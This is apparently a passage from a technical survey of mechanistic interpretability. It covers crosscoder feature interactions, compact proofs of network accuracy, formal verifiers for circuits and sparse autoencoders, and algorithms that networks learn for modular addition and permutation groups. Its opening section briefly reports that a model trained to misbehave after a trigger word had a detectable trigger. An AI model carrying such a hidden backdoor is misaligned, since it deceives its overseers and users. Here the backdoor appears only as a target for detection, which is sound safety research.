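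To test whether the dominant features accounted for the model's performance, the study removed all other features at each neuron in the second layer. This preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty raised reconstruction loss by only about 20% but halved the full reconstruction's performance, so reconstruction loss again understated the drop in performance.

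The penalty hardly affected interpretability. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict when the feature would be active. It correctly identified 88% of active examples and 92% of inactive ones, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty. The study grouped features by how strongly they interacted. Given descriptions of some members of a group, GPT-4o identified another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a model trained to misbehave after a trigger word, the trigger had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it.

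The study repeated the penalty experiment on a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant feature held more than 60% of a neuron's input. The study attributes this to each neuron needing both a sine and a cosine, so no single feature can supply all of its input. This is a useful check because the known mechanism implies a limit that the language model need not have.

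The formula allows a more precise prediction. A neuron with phase φ receives

cos(θ + φ) = cos φ cos θ − sin φ sin θ

where θ is the position on the circle. Averaged over all positions and phases, the larger of the two terms makes up about 78% of their combined size. A sine and cosine pair alone therefore doesn't explain why the loss rose sharply at 60%. The neurons may have received other waves as well, or the crosscoder may have learned something other than sines and cosines. The study measured the trade-off without comparing the crosscoder's features with the network's waves, which is the comparison that a known mechanism makes possible.

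The method gave a non-vacuous bound for individual layers of hidden neurons but no useful guarantee for any full model, because the error terms were too large over the whole network. One reason is that, in the recursion, each layer can magnify the errors from the layers before it. The study also did not fully treat attention or layer normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. The reconstructions became less reliable with depth. Substituting them for the real activations preserved over 90% of the hidden layer's contribution to performance in the first layer, but only 13% in the last.

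## Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses knowledge of a network's mechanism to write a compact proof of its accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy, so the proof also tests the explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tried to automate this method.

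### A program that returns a safe bound

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the network with those weights

Researchers write the argument once, then run C on the network that interests them. The complete proof is the argument plus a record of the run. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic, and they leave the effect of computer rounding to later work.)

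A program that always returns 0 is valid and takes almost no computation, but its bound is vacuous. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation makes programs between these extremes possible by suggesting which inputs to group together and which parts of the network to approximate.

Suppose a network seems to ignore the order of its inputs. C could then check one case for each set of inputs instead of one for each ordering, but it would have to calculate from the weights how much the order could hurt the network's performance, and allow for that. If the explanation is wrong, the allowance will be large and the bound on accuracy low, but the bound will still be true.

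Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". C gives the unexplained parts of the network whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, rather than setting them to zero or an average. Finding the exact worst case can itself take a lot of computation, so C often covers a larger but simpler set of cases, including some that no real input produces. This keeps the bound valid but lowers it further.

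They measure how much an explanation leaves open by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers that C still has to take from the network without an explanation of their values. A table with two unexplained numbers for each of 64 inputs counts as 128 dimensions.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. They chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence length at which they could run every input. They trained each network on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total, and the networks' average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

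The networks had one layer with a single attention head and no hidden neurons, so they work largely by looking up values in tables. Leaving out small effects of position, the logit for answer q is

logit(q) = Σ_i a_i · V(t_i, q) + D(t₄, q)

Here t₁ to t₄ are the input numbers, and a_i is the share of attention on t_i. The table V gives what the head adds to each logit when it attends to a number, and D gives what the last number adds without passing through the head. The shares add up to 1 and come from a third table, S. The larger S(t₄, t_i) is, the more attention t_i receives. Multiplying the network's weight matrices together gives all three tables.

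Gross and colleagues inspected these tables for one network and found that it attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. They then confirmed the pattern with statistics for all 151 networks. The attention score rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on which number comes last. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. V is largest where q equals the number attended to, so the head copies that number. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. D is small, and removing the effect of position on attention left accuracy essentially unchanged.

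This mechanism is weakest when another number is close to the largest. For the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the network gives about 53% of its attention to 40 and 47% to the three 39s, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of C. The table shows five of them, with guaranteed accuracies averaged over the 151 networks and the other figures rounded to the nearest power of two.

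| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The brute-force proof uses no explanation. Its unexplained dimensions are the 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million sequences, about a billion numbers.

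The cubic proof uses the formula for the logits. Attention produces a weighted average, so the result for a sequence with several different smaller numbers lies between the results for simpler sequences. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on all the related sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (5, 17, 40, 9), these include (5, 5, 40, 9) and (17, 17, 40, 9). C therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144. For each combination, it assumes the worst-case effect of position.

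This proof relies on the network's architecture and on order having little effect, but not on attention rising with size. It still has to read all 12,800 numbers in the three 64 × 64 tables and the two small tables for position. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage points lower.

An even shorter proof goes through only pairs of numbers, which requires using the mechanism. Since larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is, C can treat all numbers at least some gap g below the largest as a single group. It then assigns the group the worst effect that attending to any of its members could have. If a sequence contains a number inside the gap, C counts the sequence as wrong.

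The gap alone limits the accuracy that such a proof can guarantee. If the same gap g applied everywhere, about ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of the sequences would qualify, which is 94% for g = 2 and 72% for g = 6. Gross and colleagues choose the gap separately for different cases, but their proofs still count many sequences that the networks answer correctly as wrong.

The sub-cubic proof also minimises some effects separately and then adds the results, which can give a total far below the true minimum. Suppose one effect is +5 for even numbers and −5 for odd ones, while another is the reverse. Their sum is always 0, but the sum of their separate minimums is −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one effect into the other before minimising, which raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

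Short proofs are most useful when brute force is impossible. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. By sampling, Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy at about 99.5%, so sampling is better for someone who only wants a good estimate. The proof provides certainty and shows which groups of inputs the guarantee covers.

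### Using the bound to grade an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations from any source. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Both measures are necessary because, across all of Gross and colleagues' strategies, the proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of a network usually leaves something out. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter when the explanation fitted the network better. For example, proofs that treat the attention table as a single simple pattern gave tighter bounds for networks whose tables were closer to such a pattern.

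But the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The averaging step doubled it without changing the networks, the number of unexplained dimensions or the basic explanation of the mechanism. A low bound alone therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is poor or an inequality in the proof is loose.

Trying to shorten a proof can still expose a gap in understanding. Gross and colleagues could describe what the copying table V does, but they found no way to bound it that took less computation than multiplying out the matrices behind it. They concluded that they did not understand how those matrices produce the copying, and acknowledged that the proofs had not led to any qualitatively new insight into the networks.

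### Why small errors add up

The attention table S is the product of four matrices, and almost all of it is one simple pattern in which the score rises with the size of the number. C can save computation by calculating this pattern exactly and bounding the rest. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each of the four matrices, what remained looked like noise.

In the network examined most closely, the product of these leftovers changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the leftovers have little effect. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proof is supposed to avoid. The table shows the limits on the error that other methods give. The last column divides each limit by 7 to express it in steps between neighbouring numbers.

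| How the error is limited | Limit | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the leftovers and read off the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Use the most that their product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The last two methods allow for the worst direction of each matrix lining up with the worst direction of the next. This is very unlikely in matrices that look like noise, but a proof has to rule it out. The smallest and largest numbers are only 63 steps apart, so a limit of 390 steps makes the bound vacuous.

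With a more careful inequality, Gross and colleagues reduced the limit to 5.67, less than one step. The usable version that needed the least computation gave a limit of about 97, or 14 steps. If C can rely on attention only when the other numbers are at least 14 below the largest, the formula for the gap suggests that about 40% of sequences can qualify. The proofs that treated attention this way guaranteed 31.6% accuracy on average.

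The same problem affects Gromov's formula when the phases are random. With 10,000 neurons, the typical error is about 100 and the signal is 5,000. But the sizes of the unwanted waves add up to 3.5 for each neuron, so a worst-case limit on the total error that ignores the phases is 35,000, seven times the signal.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, a worst-case proof for a deep network may have to be very long or vacuous, even if the explanation behind it is essentially right. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates, which treat unexplained parts as unrelated unless there is evidence that they are connected. Such an estimate could be much closer to the truth but would not be a guarantee.

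### A theorem about a formula and a certificate for a network

An exact weight solution with evenly spaced phases avoids this problem because it has no leftovers. With six neurons per frequency, a single derivation gives a margin of 3p/2 for every odd p, but the derivation applies only to weights that follow the formula.

A compact proof covers one set of weights for one size of task. The weights can come from any training run, however untidy they are. For a different network, researchers can reuse the argument but have to run C again, and may get a different bound.

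Because the theorem allows weight errors of up to 0.02, it can be used to certify a network's accuracy. C returns a lower bound of 100% if every weight is within 0.02 of the six-neuron formula, and 0% otherwise. For p = 113, C compares about 114,000 weights with the formula, whereas running the network on all 12,769 input pairs takes about 480 million multiplications in the output layer alone. But a single weight with an error of 0.03 reduces the bound to 0%, so a practical proof for trained networks has to tolerate larger deviations from the formula.

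### Circuits with guarantees from general verifiers

General-purpose neural-network verifiers work without a formula or an explanation. A researcher specifies a network, a region of inputs and a property. The verifier calculates limits on the network's values throughout the region and tries to prove that no input in the region violates the property.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits. They fix everything outside a candidate circuit at constant values, such as zero, and require that

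|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of a chosen example. To check this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and have the verifier limit the difference between the two outputs. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the verifier can prove that the condition still holds.

They tested the method on image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on sampled inputs.

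| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled and certified | Time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits failed somewhere very close to the examples used to find them. The certified circuits hold throughout the region by construction and are only slightly larger.

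A related guarantee covers the values patched into components outside the circuit. For a chosen input, the circuit must agree with the network no matter which input from a continuous region produced those values. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages met this condition in only 33% to 63% of cases.

Hadad and colleagues also ask when removing components one at a time leads to a circuit with no smaller valid circuit inside it. This procedure works if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid. That condition can fail in the twelve-neuron network for p = 5, where deleting one neuron can reduce the margin on 0 + 0 more than deleting its whole frequency group. If a valid circuit needs a margin of at least 1 on that input, the six neurons of the other frequency form a valid circuit, but adding back five neurons from the deleted group makes it invalid.

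Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if two conditions hold. First, the circuit has to match the network for every input in a region and for every patched value from a region at least as large. Second, it must be possible to combine activations from different inputs freely. Even then, a smaller valid circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

Unlike a compact proof, these guarantees show only that a certified circuit agrees with its network near the chosen images. Both could still be wrong about what an image shows, and neither has to behave well on images outside those regions. The certificate also does not explain what the circuit computes. However, the procedure is automatic, whereas people have to write each kind of compact proof by hand. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a limited number of changes to the dataset would not change the circuit that the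 search finds. That circuit could still differ from the network on inputs outside the dataset.

### Verifiers for dictionaries in language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to dictionary methods, mainly in GPT-2, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. For one layer at a time, they proved upper bounds on the difference between the layer's activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They also tested transcoders, which imitate a layer of hidden neurons. Each guarantee covers a continuous region around the activations that a sentence produces when synonyms replace its words.

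In GPT-2's layer 1, the certified error of the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1 in every coordinate. That is still substantial, because replacing words with synonyms changed the activations by similar amounts. The certified error grew in later layers. The largest errors that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so loose bounds alone don't explain the increase.

Training a sparse autoencoder with the verifier's bounds cut the certified error at layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence were guaranteed to remain among the strongest throughout the region. The language model itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time. If the model is that unstable, an accurate list of its features would change too.

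Ladner and Althoff have not yet combined the guarantees for separate layers into one for the whole model. That would require showing that whenever a layer's input lies in its certified region, its output lies in the next layer's certified region. For the layer 6 sparse autoencoder, the region they could certify was about five times too small.

### Is accuracy too narrow a target?

One objection to compact proofs is that accuracy on a known distribution of inputs is a narrow property. People often worry about unusual inputs, deliberate attacks, or behaviour that has no simple right answer.

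Gross and colleagues reply that their template works for any formally defined distribution and score. Researchers can choose a distribution broad enough to include the unusual inputs. Since C bounds performance separately for different groups of inputs, they can also change how much each group counts without starting again. In the largest-of-four task, the cubic proof leaves an average of 4.7% of sequences without a guarantee. If no sequence becomes more than twice as common, the guaranteed accuracy is still at least 90.6%. But an attacker who used only the uncovered sequences would reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero.

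The reply is convincing for this task, where researchers can list every possible input and the right answer is obvious. It is much weaker for a language model. Nobody can list all the prompts that matter or write a formal definition of an honest answer, and understanding the mechanism doesn't provide one. Verification methods have a similar problem. Ladner and Althoff's regions are a mathematical substitute for "sentences with the same meaning", but replacing a word with a synonym can change what a sentence means.

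## Proofs for modular addition and group networks

A compact proof can use an exact weight solution by comparing margins, where the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the largest other logit. If every logit of a trained network is within ε of the same logit in its idealised network, the trained network's margin is smaller by at most 2ε. The trained network is therefore correct on every input pair where the idealised network's margin is more than 2ε.

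The twelve-neuron network that adds modulo 5 has a margin of 7.5, so its answer stays correct for any ε below 3.75. If ε is 3.7, the correct logit could fall from 6 to 2.3 and a wrong one could rise from −1.5 to 2.2, but the correct logit would still be larger.

Comparing every logit of the two networks gives ε exactly, but takes more computation than running the trained network on every input. A useful proof has to bound ε with less computation.

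### Neurons as an approximate integral

Yip and colleagues, who thought Gromov's checks too weak to establish which algorithm a network uses, tried to limit the error of a whole hidden layer. Their main network was a transformer with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 ReLU neurons. Its attention step averages the two inputs, and each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase φ. For a neuron of frequency k, let

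s = πk(n + m)/p and t = 2πkq/p

The average of the neuron's two input waves, cos(2πkn/p + φ) and cos(2πkm/p + φ), is

cos(πk(n − m)/p) · cos(s + φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the frequency group, so we can set it aside for now. ReLU acts on cos(s + φ), and the output weight multiplies the result by cos(t + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. The sum approximates the integral

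∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ

over the full circle. To evaluate it, let θ = s + φ and d = 2s − t = 2πk(n + m − q)/p. The second factor becomes

cos(2θ − d) = cos 2θ · cos d + sin 2θ · sin d

The sine term cancels over the circle, because sin 2θ has opposite signs at θ and −θ while ReLU(cos θ) is the same at both. ReLU(cos θ) is zero except between −90° and 90°, so the integral is

cos d · ∫ cos θ · cos 2θ dθ = cos d · ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = cos d · ½ (2 − ⅔) = ⅔ cos d

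This is the wave we want, ⅔ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). If the factor we set aside is negative, ReLU keeps the other half of the input wave, which has the same effect as shifting φ by 180°. This shifts the doubled output phase by 360°, so the result doesn't change. Multiplying by the factor's absolute value, |cos(πk(n − m)/p)|, gives the pizza formula.

### How tight is the error bound?

A real network has finitely many neurons with unevenly spaced phases, so its sum differs from the integral. To bound the difference, Yip and colleagues sorted each group's neurons by phase and treated each neuron as a rectangle, with its weight as the width and the curve's value at its phase φ_i as the height. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2 and applied the bound to the |x| part, because the x part integrates to zero.

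The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at any phase φ within a rectangle, the curve is at most 2|φ − φ_i| away from the rectangle's height. Adding up these differences gives a limit on the total error. Output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases add a little more error.

The limit doesn't depend on n, m or q, so one pass through the neurons covers all 59³ = 205,379 logits. The work grows with the number of neurons plus p, compared with at least the number of neurons times p² for running the layer on every pair. The table gives the results as percentages of the integral's average size. Always predicting zero would score 100%.

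| Frequency | Measured error | Proved limit | Part of the limit from phase mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% | 16% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% | 8% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% | 7% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% | 7% |

Part of the gap comes from the method rather than the network. For 128 neurons with equal weights and perfectly even phases, the basic slope argument would still give an error bound of about 18%, although the actual error would be below 0.1%. A rectangle that is too high at one point is usually too low at another, but the argument does not include this cancellation. Yip and colleagues did not find a computationally efficient way to account for it.

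The limits are too loose for the margin argument. If the four frequencies contribute equally, each with a peak of 1, the ideal margin for equal inputs is about 2.11, so the argument works with errors of up to 1.06 in each logit. The proved limits exceed this, totaling about 1.4, although the measured errors total only 0.1. The calculation also leaves out some smaller parts of the network, such as the biases, and Yip and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to bound the logits without neglecting anything.

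They also ran the calculation on the 100 of their 151 networks in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. These networks contained 358 frequency groups. The measured error was below 10% in 295 of the groups, and the median proved limit for those 295 was 47%. The integral therefore describes most groups in those 100 networks well, but the calculation did not cover the other 51 networks.

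### What the secondary waves correct

Each neuron also has a smaller wave at twice its main frequency, which compensates for the weakness of the pizza algorithm. These secondary waves act mainly through the x part of ReLU, which contributes nothing when each neuron has only its main wave. A secondary wave's phase is about 2φ + 180°, so its contribution from the first input is proportional to −cos(4πkn/p + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight cos(2πkq/p + 2φ) and summing over the group leaves a negative wave in 2n − q. The second input leaves a negative wave in 2m − q.

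These two waves produce the spurious peaks at 2n and 2m in networks with a shared lookup table, so the secondary waves partly cancel those peaks. The pattern was also common in the other runs, where the second-largest wave had twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons.

### Groups and their representations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. One element, like 0 in addition, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. When we combine three elements in a given order, the result doesn't depend on which neighbouring two we combine first.

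The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group. Each permutation rearranges the numbers 1 to 5, and the product xy means applying y first and then x. Order matters, unlike in addition. Swapping 1 with 2 and then 2 with 3 sends 1 to 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order sends 1 to 2. A network for this task receives one of the 14,400 possible pairs of permutations x and y and has to identify xy.

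A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. In addition modulo p, a rotation by 2πkn/p can represent n, with one representation for each frequency k. For permutations of three objects, the matrices can be the rotations and reflections that rearrange the corners of an equilateral triangle.

An irreducible representation is one that can't be split into smaller ones, and it plays the role that a single frequency plays in modular addition. The group of permutations of five objects has seven irreducible representations. The simplest useful one is the "sign", which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The "standard" representation rearranges five points in four-dimensional space that are all the same distance apart, just as the permutations of three objects rearrange the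 corners of an equilateral triangle.

### Two accounts of the same networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks combine group elements by multiplying matrices. In their account, the first layer looks up matrices for x and y, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output layer scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xyz⁻¹. The trace is highest when z = xy. For modular addition, it is 2 cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

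In a network with 128 hidden neurons trained on permutations of five objects, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the part of the hidden activity that matched the standard representation of xy raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.79 from uniform guessing. Deleting the parts that matched x or y alone had no effect. However, Chughtai and colleagues did not explain in detail how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices.

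Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and task but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They proposed an algorithm based on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. For example, the 24 permutations that leave 5 in place form a subgroup. Its cosets are five sets of 24 permutations, grouped by where they send 5.

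One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether xy sends 5 to 1. Its lookup tables are:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from x, if x sends this number to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value from y, if y sends 5 to this number | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values add up to zero exactly when y sends 5 to a number that x sends to 1, which means that xy sends 5 to 1. Any other sum is evidence against answers that send 5 to 1. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but other neurons can detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting number and destination, are enough to identify any permutation.

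In 128 networks trained on this task, most neurons' input values were nearly constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account doesn't predict the pattern. They also showed that counting the cosets shared by xy and z produces logits that correlate with the traces, so Chughtai and colleagues' results for the logits fit both accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi used this dispute to argue that interpretability researchers need systematic criteria for choosing between explanations.

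### Twenty-five neurons that combine permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't specify how the neurons work together. In every network they examined, each neuron showed both patterns. It used a single irreducible representation, and its values were constant within cosets. They also found relations between a neuron's input and output weights, and between different neurons.

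For the standard representation, these relations give an exact weight solution. Choose five different numbers a(1) to a(5) that add up to zero, and use one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of a starting number j and a destination i. The weights are

u(x) = a(the number that x sends to i)

v(y) = −a(the number that y sends j to)

w(z) = −⅘ if z sends j to i, and ⅕ otherwise

With a = 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, the neuron for j = 5 and i = 1 has the lookup tables shown above. Stander and colleagues' account allows other values and leaves the output weights loosely specified, but here all 25 neurons use the same five numbers.

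Adding up the neurons gives each answer z a logit of 8 minus a penalty. The penalty is the sum, over the five values of j, of ReLU(difference) between two a-values, one for the number that x sends to z(j) and one for the number that y sends j to. For z = xy, the two numbers always match, so the penalty is zero and the logit is 8. For a wrong answer, the same five a-values are paired in a different order, so the differences add up to zero but aren't all zero, and some must be positive. The smallest possible penalty is then 2, the gap between neighbouring a-values, so the margin is 2 on all 14,400 pairs and the margin argument holds for any ε below 1.

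The structure also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard one needs a set of only five points, or 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points, or 100 neurons. How often networks learn each representation corresponds more closely to the size of this set than to the representation's dimension. But which representations a network learns still varies between random seeds, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, says researchers can identify them only after training.

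### The accounts written as proofs

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses their account to compute a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. An automated search first labels each neuron with its representation and its place in the structure. The program then checks the labels, builds the idealised network and calculates its margin. The idealised network's logits depend only on how z differs from xy, so running it on one input pair gives the margin for every pair.

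The program then limits the distance between the two networks' logits. For a given input pair, let h be the list of the trained network's hidden activations and h̃ the ideal list. Let w(z) and w̃(z) be the two networks' lists of output weights for answer z. Apart from a term for the biases, the difference in the logit for z is at most

|w(z) − w̃(z)| · |h| + |w̃(z)| · |h − h̃|

where |…| is the length of a list treated as a vector. The program calculates the weight lengths once per answer and the activation lengths once per pair, so it never has to combine every pair with every answer. For 128 neurons and 120 permutations, brute force takes about 221 million multiplications in the output layer. The main steps of the proof grow with 128 × 120², or about 1.8 million. In practice, the difference was smaller, at 0.75 seconds against 2.20, and this does not include the search for the labels.

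The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because most were near either 100% or 0%. Checking every input by brute force gave an average accuracy of 100%, so the networks with guarantees near 0% also solved the task.

Wu and colleagues wrote a similar program for the coset account, and its bound was 0% for every network. The account doesn't specify how far from zero a neuron's input should be when the product lies outside the coset, or the exact output weights, so the program had to assume the worst case for both. The account also omits the output biases, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without them, but the bounds were still vacuous. They did not write a separate proof for the matrix account, which doesn't explain the ReLU step.

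### Why the other networks failed

The new account did not fit 45 of the 100 networks when Wu and colleagues inspected them, and all of these received a bound of 0%. They found two kinds of mismatch:

- In some networks, different neurons used different versions of the numbers a(1) to a(5). Such a network can still be right, but its margin may vary between input pairs, so checking one pair is no longer enough. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.
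- In others, neurons were missing for some combinations of j and i, or for the equivalent combinations in other representations. Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues' neurons approximate an integral.

The other 55 networks fitted the explanation and received an average guarantee of 91.7%. About ten of them still had guarantees below 95%, so a network can fit the explanation but deviate from it too much for a strong guarantee. The explanation fitted a smaller share of the networks trained on some other groups. On inspection, it failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five.

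A more recent theorem by He and colleagues covers part of this structure. Their proof that each squaring neuron settles on a single frequency applies to any finite group, with an irreducible representation in place of the frequency. Training also produces the relations between a neuron's input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had observed in ReLU networks. But for groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the theorem describes neurons one at a time, so it doesn't rule out either mismatch, as both concern how neurons fit together.

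### Does a failed bound refute an explanation?

Wu and colleagues say that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation but that a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it. The coset account, for example, accurately described individual neurons in all the networks they examined, but its bound was always 0% because it left too much unspecified. Some of the program's worst-case assumptions may also have been more pessimistic than necessary. For the 45 networks that did not fit the new account, the failed bounds prompted an inspection of the weights, which gave stronger evidence against the account than the bounds did.

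Interventions have the opposite weakness, since an incorrect explanation can pass them. Stander and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced their networks' loss, as the coset account predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated this on networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't use the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are the trivial one and itself. The loss still fell, from 0.071 to 0.0045. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x part largely cancels in both kinds of network, so switching to |x| doubles the useful part.

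A bound can also fail because of the quantity being bounded. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their accuracy proofs to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy. They got no meaningful bounds, even though they had used the same explanation to prove near-perfect accuracy for many of the same networks.

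## Predicting training runs that have not been done

A compact proof covers a network that already exists. Predicting a future training run is harder, because training could end at any of the many sets of weights that solve the task. Researchers have tried to predict four things:

- the form of the weights, such as whether each neuron will hold a single wave
- statistics over many neurons or runs, such as how evenly the phases will spread
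- the frequency that a particular neuron will adopt
- when the network will generalise, and how much data it needs.

We can't predict any of these from a formula alone. If we also assume that training will find a solution like the formula, we can predict the form of the weights, even for a new task. The other three predictions need a theory of training. Gromov's formula works for any assignment of frequencies to neurons that gives each frequency enough neurons, so it doesn't determine which frequency a particular neuron will learn.

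### From addition to multiplication

If a trained network follows the formula for modular multiplication in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, its weights should look irregular when the numbers are in their usual order but wave-like when they are sorted by discrete logarithm, the exponent that gives each number as a power of a primitive root. The paper confirmed this for a two-layer network with 500 neurons and modulus 97.

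*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) looked for the pattern in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 30% of the products of non-zero numbers modulo 113. Earlier work had reported that transformers use all frequencies for multiplication, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition, but reordering the numbers led to a different conclusion.

| | Ordinary order | Order of exponents |
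|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the input weights' spectrum (0 is even, 1 is fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Prominent frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen also found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, and the same mechanism in about 80% of random seeds for p = 113. Nguyen's paper wrongly lists *Grokking Modular Polynomials* among the studies that missed the pattern by using the ordinary order, although that study did reorder the weights. The prediction had already been confirmed in two-layer networks, and the new result extends it to a transformer.

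The formula did not predict how many frequencies the transformer would use, since it uses all of them and the transformer relied on only four (2, 8, 47 and 56). Given these four, however, the formula does predict the effect of deleting frequency 47. The exponents of c and 113 − c always differ by 56. Waves of frequency 2, 8 and 56 have the same value at both exponents, and only the wave of frequency 47 differs. Deleting it should therefore give the right answer and 113 minus the right answer almost the same score, as with 12 and 101 for 3 × 4.

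### How frequencies compete within a neuron

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues explain how a neuron ends up with only one. Take a neuron that uses the same lookup table for both inputs, and let a and b be the sizes of its frequency-k waves in the input and output weights. The misalignment D = 2α − γ measures how far the phases are from the relation γ = 2α. In simplified form, training changes these quantities as follows:

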